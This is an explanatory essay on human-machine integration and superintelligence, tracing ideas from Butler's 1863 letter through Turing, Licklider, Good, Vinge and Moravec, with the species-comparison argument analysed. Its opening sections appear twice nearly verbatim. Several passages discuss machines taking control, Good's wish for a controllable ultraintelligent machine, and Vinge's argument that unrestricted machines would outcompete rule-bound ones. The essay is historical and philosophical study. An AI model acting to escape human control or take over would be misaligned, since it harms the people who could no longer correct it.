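# Human-machine integration, superintelligence and the comparison with other species

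## What integration and superintelligence mean, and why their order matters

Human-machine integration, or "the merge", means joining a human brain to machines so closely that the two work as one mind. Superintelligence means a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Writers have argued about the two together since the 1860s, and two questions connect them. The first is whether humans will integrate with machines, and so share in superhuman intelligence, before somebody builds a superintelligence with nothing human in it. The second is whether, if they don't, humans would be to the machine roughly what gorillas, horses or ants are to people now.

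### Superintelligence and its forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would run on a computer, cultured brain tissue or something else. An enhanced human would therefore also qualify if the enhancement went far enough, which makes integration one possible route to superintelligence. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

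The wording has changed little since. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition assumes that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, and Chalmers grants that someone might reject that assumption. It also includes a comparison with animals, so anyone who adopts it can't present the size of the gap as a discovery.

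Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, takes the threshold for this form from Bostrom's book. The group must perform far beyond any thinking system that exists today, so an ordinary company falls short. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do.

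The guide suggests that someone who thought and worked ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Nobody knows what "ten times the quality" would mean for this task. Bostrom explains quality by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals. Running a mouse brain a thousand times faster would presumably not give it human abilities.

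Any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction may fade in the long run, but it still matters for integration. According to the guide, digital hardware has components ten million times faster than neurons and room for many more of them than a skull can hold. A person with machine parts still depends partly on neurons. Chalmers concludes that humans who want to match nonbiological minds in speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

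### Degrees of integration

A phone or an AI assistant is the loosest degree of integration, and some philosophers think it can already count as part of its owner's mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their standard example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, while Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in his notebook first. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory-encoding neurons do for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Under their test, the parity principle, a process counts as mental if we would call it mental had it happened inside a head. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies this view to AI, arguing that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources.

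*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. It ranks systems on five levels, with a notebook at the bottom, as storage. Autocomplete, which learns from its user in one direction only, is one level up and still a tool. At the next level, the person and the assistant adapt to each other, and the system becomes a component of the mind. The top level is a personal AI that works coherently across many areas of someone's life, which the paper marks as conjectural.

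So the two accounts disagree about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only a tool, and I doubt any experiment could settle it.

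## What integration and superintelligence mean, and why their order matters

Human-machine integration, or "the merge", means joining a human brain to machines so closely that the two work as one mind. Superintelligence means a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Writers have argued about the two together since the 1860s, and two questions connect them. The first is whether humans will integrate with machines, and so share in superhuman intelligence, before somebody builds a superintelligence with nothing human in it. The second is whether, if the superintelligence comes first, humans would be in roughly the same position relative to it as gorillas, horses or ants are relative to people now.

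### Superintelligence and its forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it would run on, which could be a computer or cultured brain tissue. An enhanced human would therefore also qualify if the enhancement went far enough, which makes integration one possible route to superintelligence. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they don't qualify because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

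The wording has barely changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This assumes that mice, people and machines can all be placed on a single scale, which Chalmers grants someone might reject. The definition also includes a comparison with animals, so anyone who adopts it can't then present the size of the gap as a discovery.

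In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, takes its threshold from Bostrom's book: performance far beyond any thinking system that exists today, which an ordinary company does not reach. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

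The guide suggests that someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. It is much less clear what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom explains quality through the difference between humans and other animals, which makes intuitive sense, since a mouse brain running a thousand times faster would presumably still be a mouse brain.

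Any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction may fade in the long run, but it still matters for integration. According to the guide, digital components are ten million times faster than neurons, and digital hardware has room for many more of them than a skull can hold. A person with machine parts still thinks partly with neurons. Chalmers concludes that humans who want to match nonbiological minds in speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

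### Degrees of integration

Using a phone or an AI assistant is the loosest degree of integration, and some philosophers think such a tool can already be part of its owner's mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their standard example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has dementia, finds his way there by looking up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory-encoding neurons do for Inga. Under their parity principle, a process counts as mental if we would call it mental when it happened inside a head. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies this view to AI, arguing that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from brains and other resources.

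*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) instead ranks systems on five levels. A notebook is at the lowest level, as storage. Autocomplete is one level up but still a tool, because it learns in one direction only. A system becomes a component of the mind at the third level, where the person and the assistant each adapt to the other. The top level, which the paper marks as conjectural, is a personal AI that works coherently across many areas of someone's life.

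So Otto's notebook is part of his mind on one account and only a tool on the other, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle the matter. But if using a phone counts as integration, then integration came first, years ago, and the question of order is already settled. People who ask that question usually mean a closer connection. It is clearer to call ordinary tool use "loose integration" and keep "integration" for a brain and a machine that work as one mind.

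Intelligence amplification is a wider term that covers any use of tools, interfaces or implants to raise what humans can do intellectually, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the example of a calculator, which helps someone reach the right product without making them better at mathematics. The paper also describes two hypothetical brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. One sharpens attention directly by stimulating the brain, while the other only alerts its user when her attention wanders. The paper counts both as augmentation, though only the first changes how the brain works.

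The next degree of integration is an implant that reads signals from the brain. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves that control movement, who used one at home for nearly two years to turn attempted speech into text. Other implants also send signals to the brain. In *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026) fitted a paralysed man with electrodes that pick up his intention to move and others that produce a sense of touch, and he could close his own hand around his sister's and feel it. Sending signals to the brain matters for the merge because a person whose implant only reads still receives everything from the machine through eyes and ears, as with a phone. However, producing a sensation in the thumb is still far from producing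 a thought.

Beyond implants, the examples are hypothetical. Chalmers describes gradual replacement, in which a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns how that neuron behaves and what it connects to, and replaces it once the imitation is good enough. The device then moves on to the next neuron, until none of the originals remain.

Full emulation, or uploading, copies a particular brain in enough detail that a computer can run it. Many expect the first version to be destructive. Technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) distinguish emulation, which copies the low-level workings that cause behaviour, from simulation, which copies only the outward behaviour.

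Chalmers separates the question of whether a person survives uploading into whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. On consciousness, he reasons from gradual replacement. If each new part does exactly what the old one did, the person behaves the same throughout, so consciousness must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed, or stay. He finds the last by far the most plausible, provided a machine can copy a neuron's behaviour perfectly. Identity is harder because a perfect twin would have the same organisation as you, yet its survival would be little comfort if you died. Chalmers had no settled view on identity, which leaves it uncertain whether "we" could become superintelligent by uploading. If the pessimistic answer is right, destructive uploading kills the person, even though the upload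 has human memories and values.

### Why biology belongs in the same debate

Embryo selection and gene editing do not connect people to machines, but they matter to the order because they too could make humans far smarter before machines become superintelligent. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, listed both intimate computer interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect among four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. The biological route was the only one he did not tie to progress in computer hardware.

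Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, also argues that machines alone won't be enough. The paper compares interfaces with implants of lab-grown brain tissue. Kitamura assumes that the information brain and machine must exchange while a person makes a decision can't exceed what a natural brain can process. The brain then limits how much the person can contribute to the decision, however powerful the machine, and only adding brain tissue raises that limit. The argument also assumes that the steps that make a decision yours have to happen in brain tissue, which someone who accepts Otto's notebook as part of Otto has a reason to deny.

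### Four orders, and the difference between a forecast and a wish

Four orders are possible:

- **Integration first.** Enhanced or emulated humans become the first superintelligence.
- **Separate AI first.** A nonhuman superintelligence arrives while humans are still roughly as they are now.
- **Both together.** Humans and AI systems reach it jointly. *GPT is all you need* proposes something in this spirit, "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI agents in constant partnership, with the people as irreplaceable components. Whether they would stay irreplaceable as the AI improved is of course the point in dispute.
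- **Integration after AI, with its help.** A separate AI arrives first and then enhances humans, perhaps because its designers made it value doing so.

The last of these begins the same way as the second, so when a nonhuman superintelligence first appeared, nobody could be sure which of the two was happening. Chalmers describes four options for humans in a world with such systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. If integration has to wait for the AI's help, humans will first spend an unknown length of time in isolation or inferiority, and whether they ever leave will depend on what the AI values.

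The order someone expects may differ from the order they want. Chalmers's first maxim for handling the arrival of superintelligence, for example, is "Human-based AI first (if possible)", where human-based AI includes extended humans and emulations. He thought such minds would probably keep basic human values, whose faults we at least understand, and that this path might let existing people survive into the new world. But he also thought it entirely possible that nonhuman research programmes would get there first, and that trying to deter them was unrealistic. He was less sure that his preference was morally right than that it was good for humans, since one could argue for creating an objectively better species. The Future of Life Institute's petition also separates expectation from preference. It notes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and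 its 71,390 signatories want a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. People can sign it without predicting who will reach superintelligence first or wanting humans to merge with machines.

### How the comparison with other species works as an argument

The comparison is an argument by analogy. In such an argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, a known case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the new case plausibly has that feature too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also kill pain like morphine. The resemblance was only a reason to test the guess, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it.

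Laid out the same way, the species comparison looks like this:

| | Known case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| The pair | Humans and a less capable animal | A superintelligence and humans |
| Shared relation | Humans far outperform the animal | The superintelligence far outperforms humans |
| Outcome | The animal's fate depends largely on what humans do | Human fate would depend largely on what the superintelligence does (inferred) |

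This is the core of what writers now call the gorilla problem. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as needing the same relations to hold in both cases, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The gorilla problem therefore doesn't depend on a data centre looking like an ape.

A disanalogy is a difference between the cases that weakens the conclusion, and most differences don't. In the encyclopedia's account, the philosopher Mary Hesse requires that the new case not lack the essential properties and causal relations that matter in the known one. So a critic has to find a difference that affects whatever makes the animal's fate depend on humans. Being made of silicon probably doesn't affect that. A stronger objection is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas humans design AI systems and may be able to choose what those systems value. The conclusion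 that human fate would depend on the superintelligence could survive this objection, but the conclusion that humans would fare as badly as gorillas have is more vulnerable to it. In general, a weaker conclusion is easier to support by analogy.

The analogies with gorillas, horses and ants strengthen the case less than independent examples would, because humans are the more capable party in all of them. They are repeated observations of one dominant species, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

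### Where the two questions meet

If humans themselves become the superintelligence, the right-hand column of the table has only one party instead of two. There may then be no second species to compare humans with, and the argument would not apply. This is a large part of why the order matters.

However, it works only if everyone integrates. If some people can't or won't, they still face a superintelligence, though one made up of former ordinary humans. Feygin and colleagues liken choosing the first person to upload to choosing a god, because the emulation would start with that person's personality and values and then, they believe, inevitably surpass every ordinary human. Chalmers expects human-based minds to keep the basic values of their sources, which is a relevant difference from the animal case. But he adds that one of those values, self-preservation, might lead emulations to care more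 about each other than about other people, and that nothing guarantees that good values will last through each round of enhancement.

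## 1863 to 1965: machines as a rival species or as an extension of humans

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who went to New Zealand to farm sheep, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. He then applied it to steam engines in *The Press* of Christchurch, where he argued, two years apart, both that machines would succeed humans and that machines were part of humans.

### Butler's machines as successors

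"Darwin among the Machines" is a letter to the editor from June 1863, signed "Cellarius" and reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* while animals and plants had barely changed. He thought usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for animals, so the watch, for instance, might one day drive the clock to extinction. Engineers were also making machines increasingly self-regulating, and he thought this power would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicted that humans would end up as the inferior race, and that man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

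He expected this to be comfortable, partly because people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly. He also claimed that meat-eating had added more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. That is a generous description of farming, and writers since 2019 have examined much more closely what the treatment of animals predicts.

Butler's better reason was that machines depend on people to build, feed and repair them and to turn the dead ones into new ones. He asks what would happen if every animal in Great Britain except humans died and all foreign trade stopped. A fearful number of people would die too, although people are the superior party. Machines without humans would be as badly off or worse, so they would have a reason to look after humans even if they weren't kind. The most important dependence is reproduction, because machines that could not reproduce would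 die out with the present generation.

Butler contradicts himself on how long this protection would last. He first says that the birth of machines will always remain in human hands. A few sentences later, he says machines depend on humans only until their "reproductive organs" develop. He thinks this development is remote, but admits that machines already help to make machines and that people have an interest in taking this further. The protection might therefore end through humans' own work.

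Butler ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The conclusion is strange because he has just promised humans a better life under machines than in their "present wild state". Taken at face value, it means he objected to being ruled at all, even kindly.

Butler says in his preface to *Erewhon*, a satirical novel published in 1872, that he wrote the letter before any other part of the book. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, describes how he developed the letter's argument for the novel. In the novel, he points out that machines already make most other machines, and argues that a machine can count as reproducing even if it needs help, since plants need bees to pollinate them.

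It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant any of it. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the machines' takeover an "obviously absurd theory" that he had developed for fun, to show how easily someone can make an absurd claim plausible. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. His intent does not affect whether his point about dependence is sound.

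### Butler's machines as limbs

Butler was back in England when *The Press* published "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts") in July 1865. The article begins with a late glass of hot whisky and water, but Butler said in his covering note, which Darwin Online reproduces, that he wrote it on tea and deliberated over nearly every sentence. In the article, he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. He now argues that machines are extra human limbs, and that it is a mistake to "animalise" them and expect them to triumph over mankind.

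He argues that other animals never planned the shape of their own limbs, but an ape that picked up a stick gained a new limb by choice, and its descendants kept adding more. He describes a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry. A man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", much like Otto's notebook in the example published more than a century later. In his account, the new limbs also changed the body and the mind, because carrying sticks got our ancestors used to standing upright and handling more things taught them more. Each generation inherits the inventions of the last and is shaped by them as it grows up. On this view, humans evolve through their machines, which are not a rival species.

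Mechanical limbs cost money, however, and Butler thought that the main varieties of the human race were now the rich and the poor, who differed more in physical organisation than any two peoples did. Someone who could afford a passage on an ocean steamer effectively had longer legs. The Rothschilds, a family of bankers, were "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". He said that such people were more highly organised, not that they were better. But he also likened people's respect for the rich to a dog's reverence for man, while admitting that this was open to question. In 1863 he had used the dog to describe how humans would stand in relation to machines. If integration is expensive, some people could end up in roughly that position in relation to others.

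The two articles conflict less than Butler made out. An umbrella does nothing unless somebody holds it up, so it makes sense to call it a limb. The 1863 letter was about machines that regulate themselves, and a machine is less like a limb the more it acts on its own. A steam engine might even be both a limb to the man who owns it and a master to the man who has to keep it supplied with coal.

### Turing's use of Butler

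The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea of succession in two BBC radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on a discussion programme in Manchester, he argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He concluded that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but he did not repeat Butler's reassurance that they would need us.

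In the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. People don't worry about that possibility because they have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without the animals getting much cleverer. Machines were improving much faster. This comparison is more useful than Butler's with the horse and dog because it draws attention to how fast a rival is improving.

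Scholars disagree about how much of this was a joke. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats it as mockery of people who feared computers, interprets the mention of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony, and notes that Turing called the prospect "remote". Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), lists the passage about machines taking control as an early argument for a rapid takeover.

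Turing certainly joked about the subject, telling a newspaper that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. But the evidence from Oxford University Press is weaker than it looks. The reference to *Erewhon* and the remark about the pig and the rat come from different talks, so one can't be a signal about the other. Turing's full phrase was also "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the danger could give us anxiety. He was probably making fun of human pride while believing the forecast. He didn't expect it to come true soon, and said in 1952 that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his own test for thinking.

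### Licklider's partnership and its expected end

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted something between Butler's two positions. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larva lives inside the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. Licklider distinguished this kind of partnership from the "mechanically extended man", whose machines only extend his reach or sharpen his sight. He also distinguished it from automated systems in which the remaining people do whatever nobody has managed to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped".

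Licklider's evidence that people needed a computer as a partner came from a log of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer within seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by whether he could manage the clerical work. Licklider admitted that he had studied only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical.

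Licklider proposed giving the clerical work to the computer. It would retrieve information, turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. People would form the hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. They would also set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years". Although he hoped the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought", the integration was loose and required no implant. He asked for a desk surface on which person and computer could both draw and write, wall displays, and perhaps speech recognition.

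Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership before machines could do much thinking alone. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A group studying the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but he expected those years to be the most intellectually exciting in human history.

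The fig tree and the wasp are a poor model for the future Licklider forecast. Their partnership lasts because neither can become independent of the other, whereas he expected computers to learn to manage without people. He gave no reason why computers would continue the partnership after that.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, thought the wait might end abruptly. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, agreed that until then the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership. His argument about what happens next has four steps:

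1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

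The first such machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's earlier lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) sets a lower threshold for the explosion, which begins once a machine can design a better one. That might happen while people still outperform the machine at many other tasks.

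Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that stopping at the human level would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could get that far could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had guessed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but that matching the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

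Licklider's interim lasts only while people still contribute something that machines can't, and Good's argument implies that it could end soon after a machine becomes as capable as a person. The argument doesn't establish how long it will take to build such a machine, so 500 years remains possible. But if double the money buys ultraintelligence and machines then take over the designing, people will have hardly any time alongside machines only slightly cleverer than they are, rather than the decades they might have hoped for. Good also expected the partnership to hasten its own end, because its achievements by about 1980 would probably attract large grants for further development.

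Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. A machine that can design a better one might improve it only slightly, and the next improvement might be harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the designers' ability, progress slows down. The doubled cost was also a guess. In 1962 Good had considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to raise the ceiling for machines. Enhanced humans would then come first, though he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. However, the argument for an explosion doesn't depend on when the first such machine is built.

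If Good was right, Butler's best reason for expecting machines to treat humans kindly fails. A machine that designs its own successors has a good part of the reproductive organs that Butler considered a remote prospect. It would still need factories and electricity, which people might control for a while, but it would no longer need people as designers. In 1959 Good wrote that the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that it was important to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He still wanted such a machine built early, and thought human survival depended on it. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, while conceding that the value might be negative. Vinge later replied that humans might go through the intelligence explosion themselves.

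## 1988 to 2005: the forecast that humans would become the superintelligence

In his 1993 essay, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that, for three decades, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years.

### Vinge's easier road

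Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence started from individual people, through intimate interfaces with computers or through biology. A third was a computer that wakes up on its own, and the fourth, a large network that wakes up together with its users, falls somewhere in between. Vinge grouped the networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely that amplification was "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Amplification starts with a working human mind, in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems, so nobody has to work out what a mind is and then build all of it, as they would for an AI.

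He thought this was already happening, mostly without anyone noticing. He said that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Most of the projects he suggested involved this kind of loose integration, such as software for running meetings, portable access to the network, and chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers.

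He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that the electrodes might not have to reach particular neurons, because people learn flexibly. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

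These difficulties weaken the claim that amplification is the easier road. A workstation helps its user without anyone understanding the user's brain, but a fast implant seems to require much of the knowledge that amplification was supposed to make unnecessary. The million bits per second are also less impressive than they sound, because the optic nerve already carries signals from the eyes at roughly that rate, so a person can get much of the benefit by looking at a screen.

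Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but concluded that he couldn't. He argued that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. A mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". Chalmers later treated this human inheritance as a reason to prefer human-based minds, because they would probably keep human values. They disagreed partly because Chalmers was thinking of the values people would want to keep, while Vinge was thinking of those that lead to war.

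Vinge's confidence in amplification seems to have faded. In September 1998 he joined a discussion of his ideas on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who wanted to transform humans through technology. He ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very sudden takeoff in networks of many small devices first. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third. He agreed that it might develop slowly, but thought it could be explosive once it happened, and that it could take the public by surprise by coming out of research that didn't seem relevant.

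In his talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still kept to the window of 2005 to 2030. He now distinguished gradual amplification from abrupt amplification, which he thought would not be especially safe because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He also paraphrased the writer David Brin's hopeful division of labour, in which the computer supplies scalable processing power and the organic part supplies desires and goals.

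### Vinge's comparisons with animals

Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would not serve people, just as people do not serve "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

Rabbits, like gorillas, did not design humans, so the same objection applies here. Vinge's answer was that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted one. The comparison with rabbits therefore depends on how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability. If the loss is small, builders have little reason to leave the rules out. Vinge asserted that it would be large but did not show it.

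His other comparison distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of their own time the reader would surely find a way out. He called a mind that is human except for its speed weakly superhuman. To show that strong superhumanity would take more than speed, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

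A dog's mind run at very high speed would presumably not reach human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. If so, speed alone doesn't improve every kind of mind without limit. That doesn't show that human minds have a similar ceiling, since people, unlike dogs, have learned a great deal over the last thousand years. Still, the difference between a faster mind and a more capable one matters to anyone who hopes that uploads will come first. Vinge told the Extropians that uploads in their most conservative form would be only weakly superhuman. They would look superhuman to outsiders but "would not become much greater within themselves".

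Vernor Vinge worried less about extinction than about how posthumans might treat minds like ours, which he compared to the different ways people relate to animals. A posthuman world would have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as the lower functions of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. These human-level minds might be the closest thing to humans left.

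Vinge had once thought that the best precedent for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer one. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared within a few million years. On this view, many kinds of mind appear together, and a major question is whether the first ones block the rest. Enhanced humans could be among the early ones and might influence what followed. Vinge also revived something like Butler's argument from dependence. He said that disasters can happen to anybody, so even machines that no longer need people should welcome having ordinary humans around as the "all-purpose backup".

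### Moravec's machine descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already forecast a different succession. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In his account, human culture had long been evolving faster than human genes, and machines would inherit the culture without the genes, so he did not regard the succession as oblivion. He saw machines as humanity's children, whereas Butler had called them first a rival race and then limbs.

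Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, estimated when computers would be powerful enough. He started with the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system:

1. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each reports a result about ten times a second.
2. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second.
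3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise.
4. The whole brain then does the work of 10 trillion instructions per second, about a million times what a desk computer of the time could do.

The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer would in forty, around 2029.

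The compromise in the third step looks arbitrary but has little effect on the date. If costs fall a thousandfold in twenty years, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. The rest of the forecast was weaker, because it assumed that software would be ready when the hardware was. Vinge said in 2010 that the hardware still seemed to be on track. By then the largest machines were well past 10 trillion operations per second, but none of them had human intelligence.

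Moravec had revised his forecasts before. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled that the forecast in an early article had "implausibly" depended on someone spending billions of dollars on hardware for perhaps one humanlike machine. In later versions, he predicted human competence on multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. But AI researchers were moving to smaller and cheaper machines, which reduced the computing power available to each of them, so in 1988 he changed the forecast to humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years.

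Moravec's predictions about robots were too early. He expected inexpensive computers to be able to run a general-purpose robot by about 2000, with factories as the first big market and some households to follow. But he also expected the AI industry to be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" wholesale by 2030. He thought neural networks worked best on learning tasks suited to slugs, but companies now sell something like the capabilities he predicted, built with neural networks.

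Moravec wanted people to share in the machines' discoveries. A long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people had to spend it "staring stupidly" at machines that described those discoveries in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering was inadequate. However well designed, the improved humans would presumably still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He preferred to move the mind into a machine, for instance by replacing a failing brain bit by bit with electronics.

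Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, explained why uploaded people might not stay human for long. He imagined a future economy inside computers, where programs and uploaded people both pay for memory and processing time. An uploaded person would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit in 10<sup>15</sup> bits, but that its body and surroundings might take a thousand times more. The person would also have to translate everything into familiar objects, so other programs might look like animals and data like books. He compared this to a diver trudging in a heavy suit among "acrobatic dolphins".

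To compete, the person would first drop the simulated body and then buy better mental processes from the AIs, one at a time. The result might think wonderfully clearly, but Moravec said it could not be considered human in any sense. Its concerns would be to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. Chalmers's argument that a person would stay conscious throughout gradual replacement does not carry over to this case, because it assumes that each new part does exactly what the old one did, and people in Moravec's economy buy new parts because they do something else.

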